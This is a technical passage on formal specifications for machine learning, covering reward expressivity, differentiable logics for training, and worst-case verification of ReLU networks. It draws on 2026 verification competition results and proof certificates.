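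Suppose a car's score is its long-run average speed, up to 30 m/s, if it always obeys the 5-metre rule, and 0 if it ever breaks it. As long as the car has obeyed the rule so far, a score of 30 is still possible, so the safety part is 30 for cars that always obey and 0 for the rest. The liveness part is the average speed for cars that always obey and 30 for the rest. The original score is the smaller of the two parts. A monitor in the car can detect when the safety part drops to 0, but it can never determine the long-run average.

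Discounted sums are both safe and co-safe. In the brake-wear example no weight exceeds 3, so with λ = 0.9 all steps after the first 100 together add at most 3 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ / 0.1, or about 0.0008. At ten steps a second, a ten-second recording therefore determines the discounted cost almost exactly, but it does not constrain the long-run average at all.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, from a numerical reward after each step. The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. A Markov reward depends only on the current step. The policy's score is normally the expected discounted sum of its rewards, so a claim about the score is about an average over random runs.

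According to the "reward hypothesis", maximizing a sum of rewards can capture any goal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a precise version of this, in which a designer names a set of acceptable policies and wants a Markov reward that makes all of them optimal and every other policy worse. No such reward exists for some tasks, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may go left, right, up or down as long as it never changes direction.

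A Markov reward determines which actions are optimal in each state separately. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal policies, then left and up are both optimal in every state, so any policy that mixes them is optimal too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all policies that choose only from a fixed set of allowed actions in each state. Therefore, no Markov reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would score just as well.

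Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm requires a model of the environment, which is a limitation because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

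The result is weaker than it may sound, for two reasons. First, a designer who is satisfied with one particular deterministic policy can simply reward the action it takes in each state. The difficulty arises only when the designer wants to allow several policies. Second, the result depends on what counts as the state. If the state of the grid includes the agent's previous move, a penalty for changing direction expresses the task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a simple construction of this sort resolves one of the counterexamples, a task in which the agent must take different actions in two states.

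### Why formulas are hard to learn from

Designers can also state the task as a temporal formula and score a policy by the probability that its trace satisfies the formula. They then don't need to invent rewards, but learning is harder. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask when a learner can guarantee a good policy for a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula after finitely many trials. They require the learner to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that in every environment it must find a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of trials may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

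They prove that a formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, which means that some fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true. Their argument uses a formula that requires the agent to reach a goal eventually, and two environments that a learner cannot easily tell apart. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise changes nothing, while action 2 leads to a trap with the same probability. In the second, the actions are swapped. The agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps repeating the right action, but never if it keeps repeating the wrong one.

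Until the learner has seen at least one action lead somewhere, it knows nothing about which environment it is in. In at least one of the two, it will then produce a bad policy with probability at least one half. The chance that N trials all leave it where it started is (1 − p)^N, so its chance of failure is at least (1 − p)^N / 2. To keep this below δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For a failure probability of 5 per cent, that comes to 230 trials if p is one in a hundred and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of trials is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms in this pair of environments, and the number of samples needed for 90 per cent reliability rose steeply as p fell.

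Discounted rewards avoid the problem by making the rare event unimportant. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of λ = 0.99 and p at one in a million. The right action has an expected discounted reward of only about 0.0001, so a learner that picks the wrong action is still within 0.0001 of the best score.

The same two environments also rule out a guarantee for "never enter the trap". Alur, Bansal and colleagues reached this result for safety and reachability at about the same time, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The 5-metre rule is therefore not PAC-learnable without a time limit, but "the gap stays above 5 metres for the next 200 steps" is PAC-learnable because it is finitary. The time limit makes very little difference for a car whose approach takes twenty seconds.

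These theorems concern learning in an unknown environment. If the transition probabilities are known, algorithms can compute the best policy for a formula directly. Yang and colleagues point out that knowing a minimum for the nonzero probabilities is also enough for a guarantee, since it limits how small p can be. The guarantee then depends on that minimum being correct, which is hard to check because data on rare events are scarce.

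### Reward machines and discounted logic

Later work has tried to keep the formula and still learn from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the car's score is the long-run average of a Markov reward, then for any choice of rewards, a car that visits once and then drives on forever scores the same as one that never visits, because a single detour does not change the long-run average.

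A reward machine can do this. It is a small automaton that runs alongside the environment and whose state helps to determine the reward. Here it needs three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one. If it gives a reward of 1 per step after exactly one visit and 0 otherwise, a car that visits once has an average reward of 1, and the other cars have an average reward of 0. The paper proves that every formula of linear temporal logic has a reward machine for which the policies with the highest average reward also have the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The machine does not depend on the transition probabilities, so a designer can build it before learning starts.

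Alur and colleagues proved that, if the environment is left unchanged, there are formulas for which discounted sums cannot replace averages, even with a reward machine. But averages are not PAC-learnable either. The 2024 paper gives an algorithm whose policies approach the best one in the limit, but it provides no bound at any point in training on how far the current policy is from the best. The result settles an open question about what is learnable in principle, but an engineer cannot use it to certify the policy obtained when training stops.

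Other methods attach adjustable parameters to the formula, so that the learner solves an easier problem that approaches the original as the parameters approach a limit. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) calls these easier problems proxies, because no actual run reaches the limit. The first such translation, from 2014, was also partly wrong, and other researchers found counterexamples to it in 2019. The 2023 paper's positive result covers objectives whose value a program can compute to any desired precision from a finite beginning of the trace. These include discounted sums but, among Boolean formulas, only the finitary ones.

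A discounted logic meets this condition by changing what the formula means. For instance, a discounted "always" could score 1 if the rule holds forever and 1 − λⁿ if the car first breaks it at step n. With λ = 0.99, breaking the rule at step 10 scores about 0.1, while breaking it at step 1,000, 100 seconds into the drive, scores 0.99996. A policy within 0.001 of the best score could therefore hit something on every trip, if the collision happens late enough. The designer can move λ closer to 1, but the learner then needs more trials.

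### Priorities instead of sums

A designer with several requirements usually combines their scores in a weighted sum. Suppose a car can stop for a pedestrian in two ways. If it brakes gently, it stops 4.9 metres away, which is 0.1 metres too close. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops farther away than the rule requires but exceeds a comfort limit of 4 m/s² by 4 m/s². With a penalty of 10 per metre too close and 1 per m/s² over the comfort limit, the total penalty is 1 for gentle braking and 4 for hard braking, so gentle braking scores better. It also scores better on the robustness degree of the two requirements together, which is −0.1 for gentle braking and −4 for hard braking.

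A rulebook, the hierarchy of requirements that Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry cite, keeps a separate score for each rule and ranks the rules. To compare two traces, one finds the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ and prefers the trace that violates it less. If the distance rule ranks above the comfort rule, the car brakes hard. Some rulebooks leave some rules unranked against each other, so the ranking may not determine which of two traces is better, and the planner then needs another way to choose.

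Raising the distance penalty above 40 per metre would reverse the first result, making the weighted sum choose hard braking. But if gentle braking left the car only 1 centimetre too close, the penalty would have to exceed 400 per metre. Smaller shortfalls would require even higher penalties, so no fixed weights reproduce the priority order in every case.

A fixed penalty per metre of shortfall can always agree with the rulebook if the scores are coarse enough. For example, a penalty of 41 per metre works if the engineers round every shortfall to the nearest 10 centimetres and braking can never exceed the comfort limit by more than 4 m/s². Rounding also improves the rulebook, because without it the car would brake at full force to gain one centimetre.

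## Turning a formula into a cost function, and which laws of logic survive

A rulebook keeps its scores separate, but networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces a single number called the loss. A truth value doesn't work as a loss because a tiny change in the weights almost never turns "false" into "true", so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Differentiable logics solve this by translating a formula into a number that changes gradually with the weights. Each comparison becomes a function of the network's output, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes an arithmetic operation.

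Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry describe a trade-off in which Boolean specifications are easier to compose and objective functions are easier to optimize. Differentiable logics are a good test of this claim because they turn a Boolean specification into an objective function.

Suppose the braking car's network must output an estimate d̂ of at most 50 metres for an obstacle 41 metres away. DL2, a logic designed in 2019 for training networks, turns this into the penalty max(d̂ − 50, 0). An estimate of 58 metres costs 8, and any estimate up to 50 costs nothing. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, write the whole training objective as the average over the training data of

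prediction loss + λ × (largest formula loss within distance ε of the training input),

where λ sets the weight of the formula. Each training step first searches near the training image for an image with a high formula loss, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there.

### Several ways to compute "and"

Fuzzy logics, which long predate their use in training neural networks, give each statement a degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true). They differ in how they combine two degrees, a and b.

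| Logic | "a and b" | Result for a = 0.5, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0.2 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 0 |
| Product | a × b | 0.1 |

All three agree with ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1, but they behave differently in training. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the product rises to 0.12, while the other two results stay the same. DL2 uses penalties, so 0 means true and larger numbers are worse. Its "and" adds the penalties, and its "or" multiplies them, which gives 0 if either part is true.

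Ordinary "and" is idempotent, meaning that "p and p" is equivalent to p. Gödel's minimum keeps this law, but repeating a statement lowers its degree from 0.5 to 0.25 in product logic and doubles its penalty in DL2. This could easily matter when teams merge specifications. If two teams both include the 5-metre rule, the duplicate doesn't change the Boolean requirement, but the DL2 loss counts the rule twice.

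Ordinary "and" is also associative, meaning "(p and q) and r" is equivalent to "p and (q and r)", so the grouping of a long list of requirements doesn't matter.

Training adds the requirement that improving one conjunct should improve the score of the whole conjunction. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) call this shadow-lifting in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*. The minimum lacks this property because it depends only on the worst conjunct, so progress on the others leaves the score unchanged.

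### Three properties that exclude one another

No conjunction can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting. Let f(a, b) be the score of "a and b". By associativity and then idempotence,

f(a, f(a, b)) = f(f(a, a), b) = f(a, b).

If f strictly increases in its second argument, equal results require equal second arguments, so f(a, b) = b. The same reasoning applied to the first argument gives f(a, b) = a. These results contradict each other when a and b differ.

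This argument uses a stronger assumption than Varnai and Dimarogonas's definition, which requires a positive slope only at points where all conjuncts have the same nonzero score. They present the incompatibility in a remark with an example, although later papers call it a theorem. The incompatibility still holds under their weaker definition if f is smooth at those points. For a fixed nonzero score a, let g(y) = f(a, y). The equation above gives g(g(y)) = g(y), so the slope s of g at y = a satisfies s² = s, and a positive slope must be 1. But Varnai and Dimarogonas also prove that a smooth, idempotent and commutative conjunction of two terms has slope 1/2 there, since raising both terms by some amount must raise the result by the same amount.

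They chose to give up associativity. Their conjunction is a weighted average that gives the smallest score the most weight. When all scores ρᵢ are positive, the weight of each is exp(−ν(ρᵢ − ρₘᵢₙ)/ρₘᵢₙ), and a larger ν brings the result closer to the minimum. With ν = 3 and scores of 1, 1 and 2, combining the two 1s first gives 1.047, while combining a 1 with the 2 first gives 1.022. The operator therefore takes all the scores at once.

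The conjunction's score can also fall when one requirement improves. Suppose one requirement fails with a score of −1. As the other requirement's score rises from −1 to −0.5, the conjunction rises from −1 to −0.93, but as that score rises further to 0, the conjunction falls back to −0.97. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that every conjunction with all six of their desired properties must behave similarly. Flinkow and colleagues describe shadow-lifting as strict increase in every argument, a stronger condition that this operator doesn't meet.

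### What the machine-checked proofs established

In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) encoded six logics in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant, which accepts a proof only if it can check every step. They call a logic sound if every formula that scores as completely true is true in ordinary logic, and every formula that scores as completely false is false. The table combines their results with those of their 2026 paper, in which they looked for sound proof rules (rules for deriving formulas from one another). Conjunction is commutative in all six logics.

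| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting | Sound | Sound proof rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Yager | no | yes | no | no | unknown |
| Product | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes | yes, without "not" | yes |
| STL (Varnai and Dimarogonas) | yes | no | yes | yes, without "not" | unlikely |

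Łukasiewicz logic is unsound because its "or" adds degrees of truth, up to a maximum of 1, so combining false statements can give one that counts as completely true. In the 2024 encoding, the false statement "3 ≤ 2" has degree 0.8 because 3 is not much larger than 2, so "3 ≤ 2 or 3 ≤ 2" has degree 1.

Negation makes STL unsound when a statement scores 0. The true statement "3 = 3" scores 0, so 0 has to count as true. Negation reverses the sign, which leaves 0 unchanged, so "not 3 = 3" would also count as true. Affeldt and colleagues therefore proved soundness only for formulas without negation. No one had previously proved it for any part of this logic.

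The work also exposed errors in published proofs. The team's own earlier paper had treated Yager logic as sound by analogy with other fuzzy logics, overlooking that it generalizes Łukasiewicz logic. Some of the comparison formulas in that paper could also produce degrees outside the range from 0 to 1. The shadow-lifting proof of Varnai and Dimarogonas was incomplete: it worked through the case of a negative minimum and said that the positive case followed the same pattern. Affeldt and colleagues proved both cases, for which they first had to add L'Hôpital's rule to the proof assistant's library. (Their paper says it was the negative case that had been missing.)

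In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) reconsidered what it means for a law to fail. Logicians have long studied systems with two kinds of "and", one that treats "A and A" as "A" and one that counts the repetition. If DL2 has the minimum as its first "and" and addition as its second, it satisfies the standard axioms for such systems, called residuated lattices. So do the four fuzzy logics. The STL conjunction satisfies them only in the limit as ν goes to infinity, where it becomes the minimum and loses shadow-lifting. They found that only product logic and DL2 combine this algebra with shadow-lifting and sound proof rules.

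### Smooth versions of the robustness degree

The robustness degree of a temporal formula uses minimums and maximums, so it has the same shadowing problem. Engineers often replace the minimum of m numbers with

−(1/β) × ln(e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βaₘ)).

In *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020) prove that this is never above the true minimum and at most ln(m)/β below it. The error is largest when all the numbers are equal. For a twenty-second approach with 200 steps and β = 10, the bound is 0.53 metres. A car that stays exactly 5.4 metres from the obstacle obeys the 5-metre rule with a margin of 0.4, but its smooth score is −0.13. Raising β reduces the error but also concentrates the gradient on the smallest margin, which brings back the shadowing problem.

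An error in this direction is safe, because a positive score still proves that the rule holds. The matching formula for the maximum, (1/β) × ln(e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₘ)), overestimates instead. Suppose a car must eventually slow to 0.2 m/s, but its lowest speed is 0.3 m/s, which it holds for two steps. The margin at both steps is −0.1. With β = 5, the smooth maximum is −0.1 + ln(2)/5, or about +0.04, so the score is positive even though the car never met the requirement.

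Gilpin and colleagues instead approximate the maximum with a weighted average, in which each aᵢ has weight e^(βaᵢ). This average never exceeds the largest number, and in this example it is −0.1. When it is combined with the logarithmic minimum, the score of a whole formula never exceeds its true robustness degree. For this to hold, the engineer must first rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to basic predicates, because negating an underestimate makes it an overestimate.

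In *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023) examine all four ways to pair a logarithmic or averaging minimum with a logarithmic or averaging maximum. Gilpin's pairing is the only one for which a positive score proves satisfaction. With an averaging minimum and a logarithmic maximum, a negative score proves a violation, which is useful when searching for counterexamples. The other two pairings guarantee neither for any finite β. All four approach the exact robustness degree as β grows.

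The impossibility result also applies to "or", because its proof uses nothing specific to "and". The averaging maximum is idempotent and has a positive slope where its inputs are equal, so it cannot be associative. The logarithmic maximum is associative and strictly increasing, so it cannot be idempotent. It gives a + ln(2)/β for "a or a", and the surplus ln(2)/β made the slow car's score positive.

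Flinkow and colleagues accept that surplus in their quantitative linear logic (QLL), which uses the logarithmic formulas for both "and" and "or", with a parameter p in place of β. Repeating a requirement changes the loss by at most ln(2)/p, whereas in DL2 it doubles the penalty. They prove that the sign of the loss matches the truth of the formula, but only in the limit of infinite p.

### Training against a formula, then checking it

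Property-driven training uses the same specification twice, as a loss during training and as a claim for a verifier to check afterwards. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the engineer trains again. Translating the property by hand each time can produce two different requirements. In Vehicle, a specification language, the engineer writes the property once, and a compiler produces both the loss and the input for the verifier. The compiler is only as reliable as the logic it uses, so Affeldt and colleagues wanted machine-checked proofs.

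Flinkow and colleagues compared seven logics in this way. They trained small image classifiers for 100 epochs with five random seeds, using the same settings for every logic. They then passed the properties to the verifier Marabou through Vehicle, with 30 seconds per query. One property required a classifier of handwritten digits to keep the correct label when each pixel changed by up to 0.2. The table gives average percentages of test images. An image withstands an attack if a gradient-based search finds no violation near it.

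| Training loss | Correct label | Withstood attack using own loss | Withstood attack using QLL loss | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No formula | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Product | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Yager | 97.5 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
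| STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | same attack | 46.0 | 30.0 |

With product logic, the search that used the training loss found no violation near 94.3 per cent of the images, but the verifier found counterexamples for almost all the images it checked. The fuzzy losses become flat as soon as the correct label has the highest score, so the search has no gradient to follow towards a nearby violation. A developer who tested the network only with the training loss would have thought it was robust.

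QLL did best here, but the proved share varied widely between seeds (a standard deviation of 23 points), and QLL's designers ran the test. On a simpler property, which required only that the score for the correct digit exceed a fixed threshold, QLL and STL tied at 93.4 per cent, against 24.2 for DL2. That formula has no "and" or "or", so the laws of logic cannot explain the gap. The likelier reason is that DL2's penalty stops at zero once the comparison holds, while the other two losses keep rewarding a larger margin.

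In tests on photographs of dice, one rule forbade predicting two opposite faces together. The best QLL and STL settings were nearly tied on this rule, at 82.9 and 82.4 per cent. When the rule also required one face of each opposite pair, no logic reached 15 per cent. Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments purely demonstrative and say they cannot separate the effect of the connectives from the effect of the range of the loss.

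A low training loss does not prove that the property holds on unseen inputs, whichever logic produces the loss. Many networks have zero loss on every image in a finite training set and violate the property elsewhere. Searching around each image helps, but the search may miss the worst case, as it did with product logic. Averaging can also hide failures, since an average penalty of 0.001 metres over 10,000 images is compatible with one estimate that exceeds its limit by 10 metres. Flinkow and colleagues have no bound that links the loss to whether the property holds. Such a bound would save a lot of computing, since verification took almost nine days in their experiments and training took less than four. Without one, a guarantee has to come from a verifier after training or from statistics on fresh samples.

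Another option is to build the rules into the network's architecture. In the experiments of *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025), which included Sudoku puzzles and sums of handwritten digits, this approach performed best, while adding logic to the loss only slightly improved on an ordinary network. The digits the network outputs then always satisfy the rules, though it may still misclassify a digit. However, the system has to run the logical inference on every query, not just during training.

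### Does the trade-off hold?

Gödel's minimum is quantitative, yet engineers can regroup, reorder and repeat its conjuncts as freely as in ordinary logic, so Boolean specifications are not easier to compose than every objective function. If the loss must also reward progress on every conjunct, it has to give up at least one of these laws. Without idempotence, the loss depends on how often a requirement appears, though an engineer can limit this effect by removing duplicates or by using QLL with a large p. Giving up associativity seems worse for large specifications, because software that regroups a formula then changes what the network learns.

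An objective function is clearly easier to optimize than a bare truth value, but a smoother objective function isn't always easier to optimize than a less smooth one. Varnai and Dimarogonas tested their smoother conjunction on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two regions, with 25 runs per setting. The robot learned to satisfy the task in 20 to 25 per cent fewer iterations with their conjunction than with the minimum. But when the learner had no initial guidance, only 60 per cent of runs with their conjunction found a feasible solution, compared with 84 per cent with the minimum. In the digit experiment, training reduced the product-logic loss but didn't make the network robust.

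Engineers can avoid much of the trade-off by combining requirements as Boolean formulas and generating the loss from the combined formula, as Vehicle allows. A repeated rule may still distort training, but it doesn't change what the verifier has to prove.

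## Worst-case guarantees: proving a property for every allowed input

A verifier cannot run a network on every image in a region, because there are far too many. It calculates with whole sets of inputs instead. Most verifiers handle networks of rectified linear units, each of which computes ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

is small enough to verify by hand. Let x be anything from −1 to 1, and require y ≤ 1.5.

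The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes ranges through the network instead of numbers. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so each unit's output lies in [0, 1] and the sum of the two outputs lies in [0, 2]. Since 2 exceeds 1.5, the method neither proves nor refutes the requirement. The network computes |x|, so its true maximum is 1. The range [0, 2] is too wide because it allows both units to output 1 at once, which no single x can produce.

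Splitting the region at 0 solves the problem. The second unit outputs 0 on [0, 1], and the first unit outputs 0 on [−1, 0], so y lies in [0, 1] on both halves. The halves cover the region, so the requirement holds for every allowed x.

### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. If z can be anything from l to u, with l < 0 < u, the graph of ReLU(z) lies below the straight line between its end points:

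ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

It also lies above the line αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper lines (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2 add up to 1, so this method proves y ≤ 1 without splitting.

The choice of lower slopes affects how tight the bound is. With a slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, the lower bound on y is x, which proves only that y ≥ −1. If the slopes are equal, the x terms cancel, which proves that y ≥ 0. The contest winner α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to tighten its bounds.

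Even the best lines can be too loose. The function

w = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The best upper bound that linear relaxation can give on [−1, 1] is 0.75, so it cannot prove w ≤ 0.6. If the verifier considers negative and positive x separately, it can. For negative x, both units output 0. For positive x, the first unit outputs exactly x, and a slope of 1/2 for the second gives w ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

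### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier bounds the output over the input region. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the region and repeats the process on each piece until it has proved the property on all of them or found a counterexample.

A verifier can split the problem on the inputs or on the units. Cutting the input region into smaller boxes works well for a network with five inputs, but an image has thousands of pixels, and each adds a direction in which to cut. For image networks, verifiers usually split on a unit, treating the cases where its input is positive and negative separately. Once the sign is fixed for every unit, the network is linear on the remaining piece, and a linear program can decide exactly whether that piece contains a violation, so the method is complete. If n units can have either sign, there may be up to 2ⁿ pieces, so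 the method's speed depends on having bounds tight enough to settle most pieces in large groups.

A method that computes bounds without splitting can be sound, but it is incomplete, so on some true properties it will return "unknown" however long it runs. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 contest, shows roughly how far such a method gets. It uses gradients to search for counterexamples, then tries linear bounds. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. On malware classifiers it came within one proof of the winner. On one set of image classifiers it proved nothing, though the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which simple linear bounds were enough.

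### How hard verification is

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) recounts that the 2017 paper introducing the verifier Reluplex proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by a reduction from 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when this clause fails (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1) and 0 in the other seven cases. Adding up one such unit per clause therefore gives the number of failed clauses.

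The function w above rules out fractional inputs, because between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. If the network adds one copy of w for each variable to the count of failed clauses, the total can reach 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A program that could verify every ReLU network could therefore solve 3-SAT. The contest includes 100 networks that encode formulas in much this way, and four tools, including the winner, solved them all.

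Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Verifying that the property holds is the complement of that problem, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

NP-completeness implies that a complete verifier can run in polynomial time only if P = NP, but it does not imply that complete verifiers need exponential time. That stronger claim relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, with a formal version in the proof assistant Lean.

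OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) does not make verifiers any faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that it is NP-hard even to approximate a network's maximum output within any constant factor. Their other results suggest that the number of inputs has to appear in the exponent of the running time, so a large network can be hard to verify even if it has few inputs. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) finds that exact verification remains hard after random changes to the weights, so the hardness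 does not seem to depend on finely tuned weights.

Verification is harder still if the property must also hold after small changes to the weights, for example from retraining. A network without ReLU units computes a linear function, so a linear program can verify it quickly. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that if each weight may vary within a tiny interval, verifying even these networks is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Polynomials appear because the network's output depends on products of uncertain weights from successive layers.

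### What verifiers could do in 2026

All these results concern the hardest cases, but many networks that people want to verify are easier. The main track of the 2026 contest had 3,373 tasks, on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN solved 94 per cent of the tasks. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 92 per cent, ahead of tools that research groups had developed over several years. PyRAT and NeuralSAT each solved just under 80 per cent. The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

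| Property | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance: correct turn advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power grid: predicted settings nearly meet physical limits | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Photographs, very large network: local robustness | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs, 100 classes: local robustness | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
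| Photographs, vision transformers: local robustness | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, mostly two-valued weights: local robustness | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Generated images of a vehicle: correct distance estimate | 0.5–68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Drone controller: stability | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

Difficulty depends less on the number of parameters than on the size of the input region and the type of unit. The winning tool handled the largest network easily but failed on more than a third of the tasks for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Progress is easier to judge on a fixed problem, such as the aircraft tasks from 2017. At that time they took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 of them within a limit of 116 seconds per task.

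The 94 per cent applies to tasks that the designers chose, often removing the easy ones and sometimes those with obvious counterexamples, so it is not a success rate for networks in general. Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such classifier for small photographs labels 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and for 66.0 per cent of the test images α,β-CROWN proved that the correct label stays the same under any change of up to 2/255 of the colour range in each pixel. When researchers trained the same design for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. An error rate of about two images in five is too high for a detector in a car, even if its other answers can be proved.

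False counterexamples account for many of the contest's wrong answers. Agate had 955 incorrect results, largely because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. False proofs are harder to detect. SobolBox samples the input region, searches near the samples with extreme outputs, and answers "proved" if it finds no violation. Its description calls these answers unsound, yet the contest credited it with 204 proofs.

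Another tool, ACT, placed first on the transformer benchmark by reporting proofs for all 200 tasks, while the contest's overall winner proved 123. But ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. It may be better at transformers, or some of its transformer proofs may be wrong. We can't tell which from the contest results, because nobody has found a counterexample to those proofs.

### Certificates that others can check

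The remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a proof as a tree that records each split, with a list of numbers at the end of every branch. For the network |x|, the tree has one split and two branches. Suppose that x ≥ 0 and that y violates the requirement. Then

x ≤ 1, y − x ≤ 0 and −y ≤ −1.5.

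Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so this half contains no violation. The certificate for this half is (1, 1, 1), the list of multipliers that produces the contradiction. The same list works for the other half, with x replaced by −x.

In general, a branch has a set of linear constraints Az ≤ b. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checker must confirm that none of the multipliers λ is negative, that λᵀA = 0, and that λᵀb < 0. The checker only has to multiply and add fractions, which it can do exactly. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) points out that nobody then has to trust the solver that found the multipliers.

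The main obstacle is the size of the proof. A counterexample is a single input, but a proof has to cover every branch of the search, and the number of branches can be exponential in the number of units (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). The contest requires tools to submit counterexamples but not proofs, although Ladner and colleagues name proof submission as a longer-term goal. For now, α,β-CROWN's proofs depend on its code being correct.

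Some certificates do not prove a property for every allowed input. *Verification Certificates*, part of the documentation for TorchLean, a neural-network library for Lean, describes how Lean checks the output of α,β-CROWN. Lean confirms that each box lies inside the input region and that the bound reported for it is good enough, but does not check how the bound was computed. The listed checks also do not require the boxes to cover the region. For the network |x| on [−1, 1], a file with only the boxes [−1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1] would pass, although it omits nine tenths of the inputs.

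### Rounding

Even an exact certificate does not cover the rounding in the car's computer. Rounding depends on precision, as in the earlier example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, but also on the order of addition, which can depend on details that no engineer would think to report. Szász and colleagues built a digit classifier that was right on 98.11 per cent of test images when a software library processed them one at a time, and on 0.11 per cent when the same library processed them in batches of ten on the same type of processor. The batch size changed the order in which the software added numbers, and a hidden part of the network detected the change.

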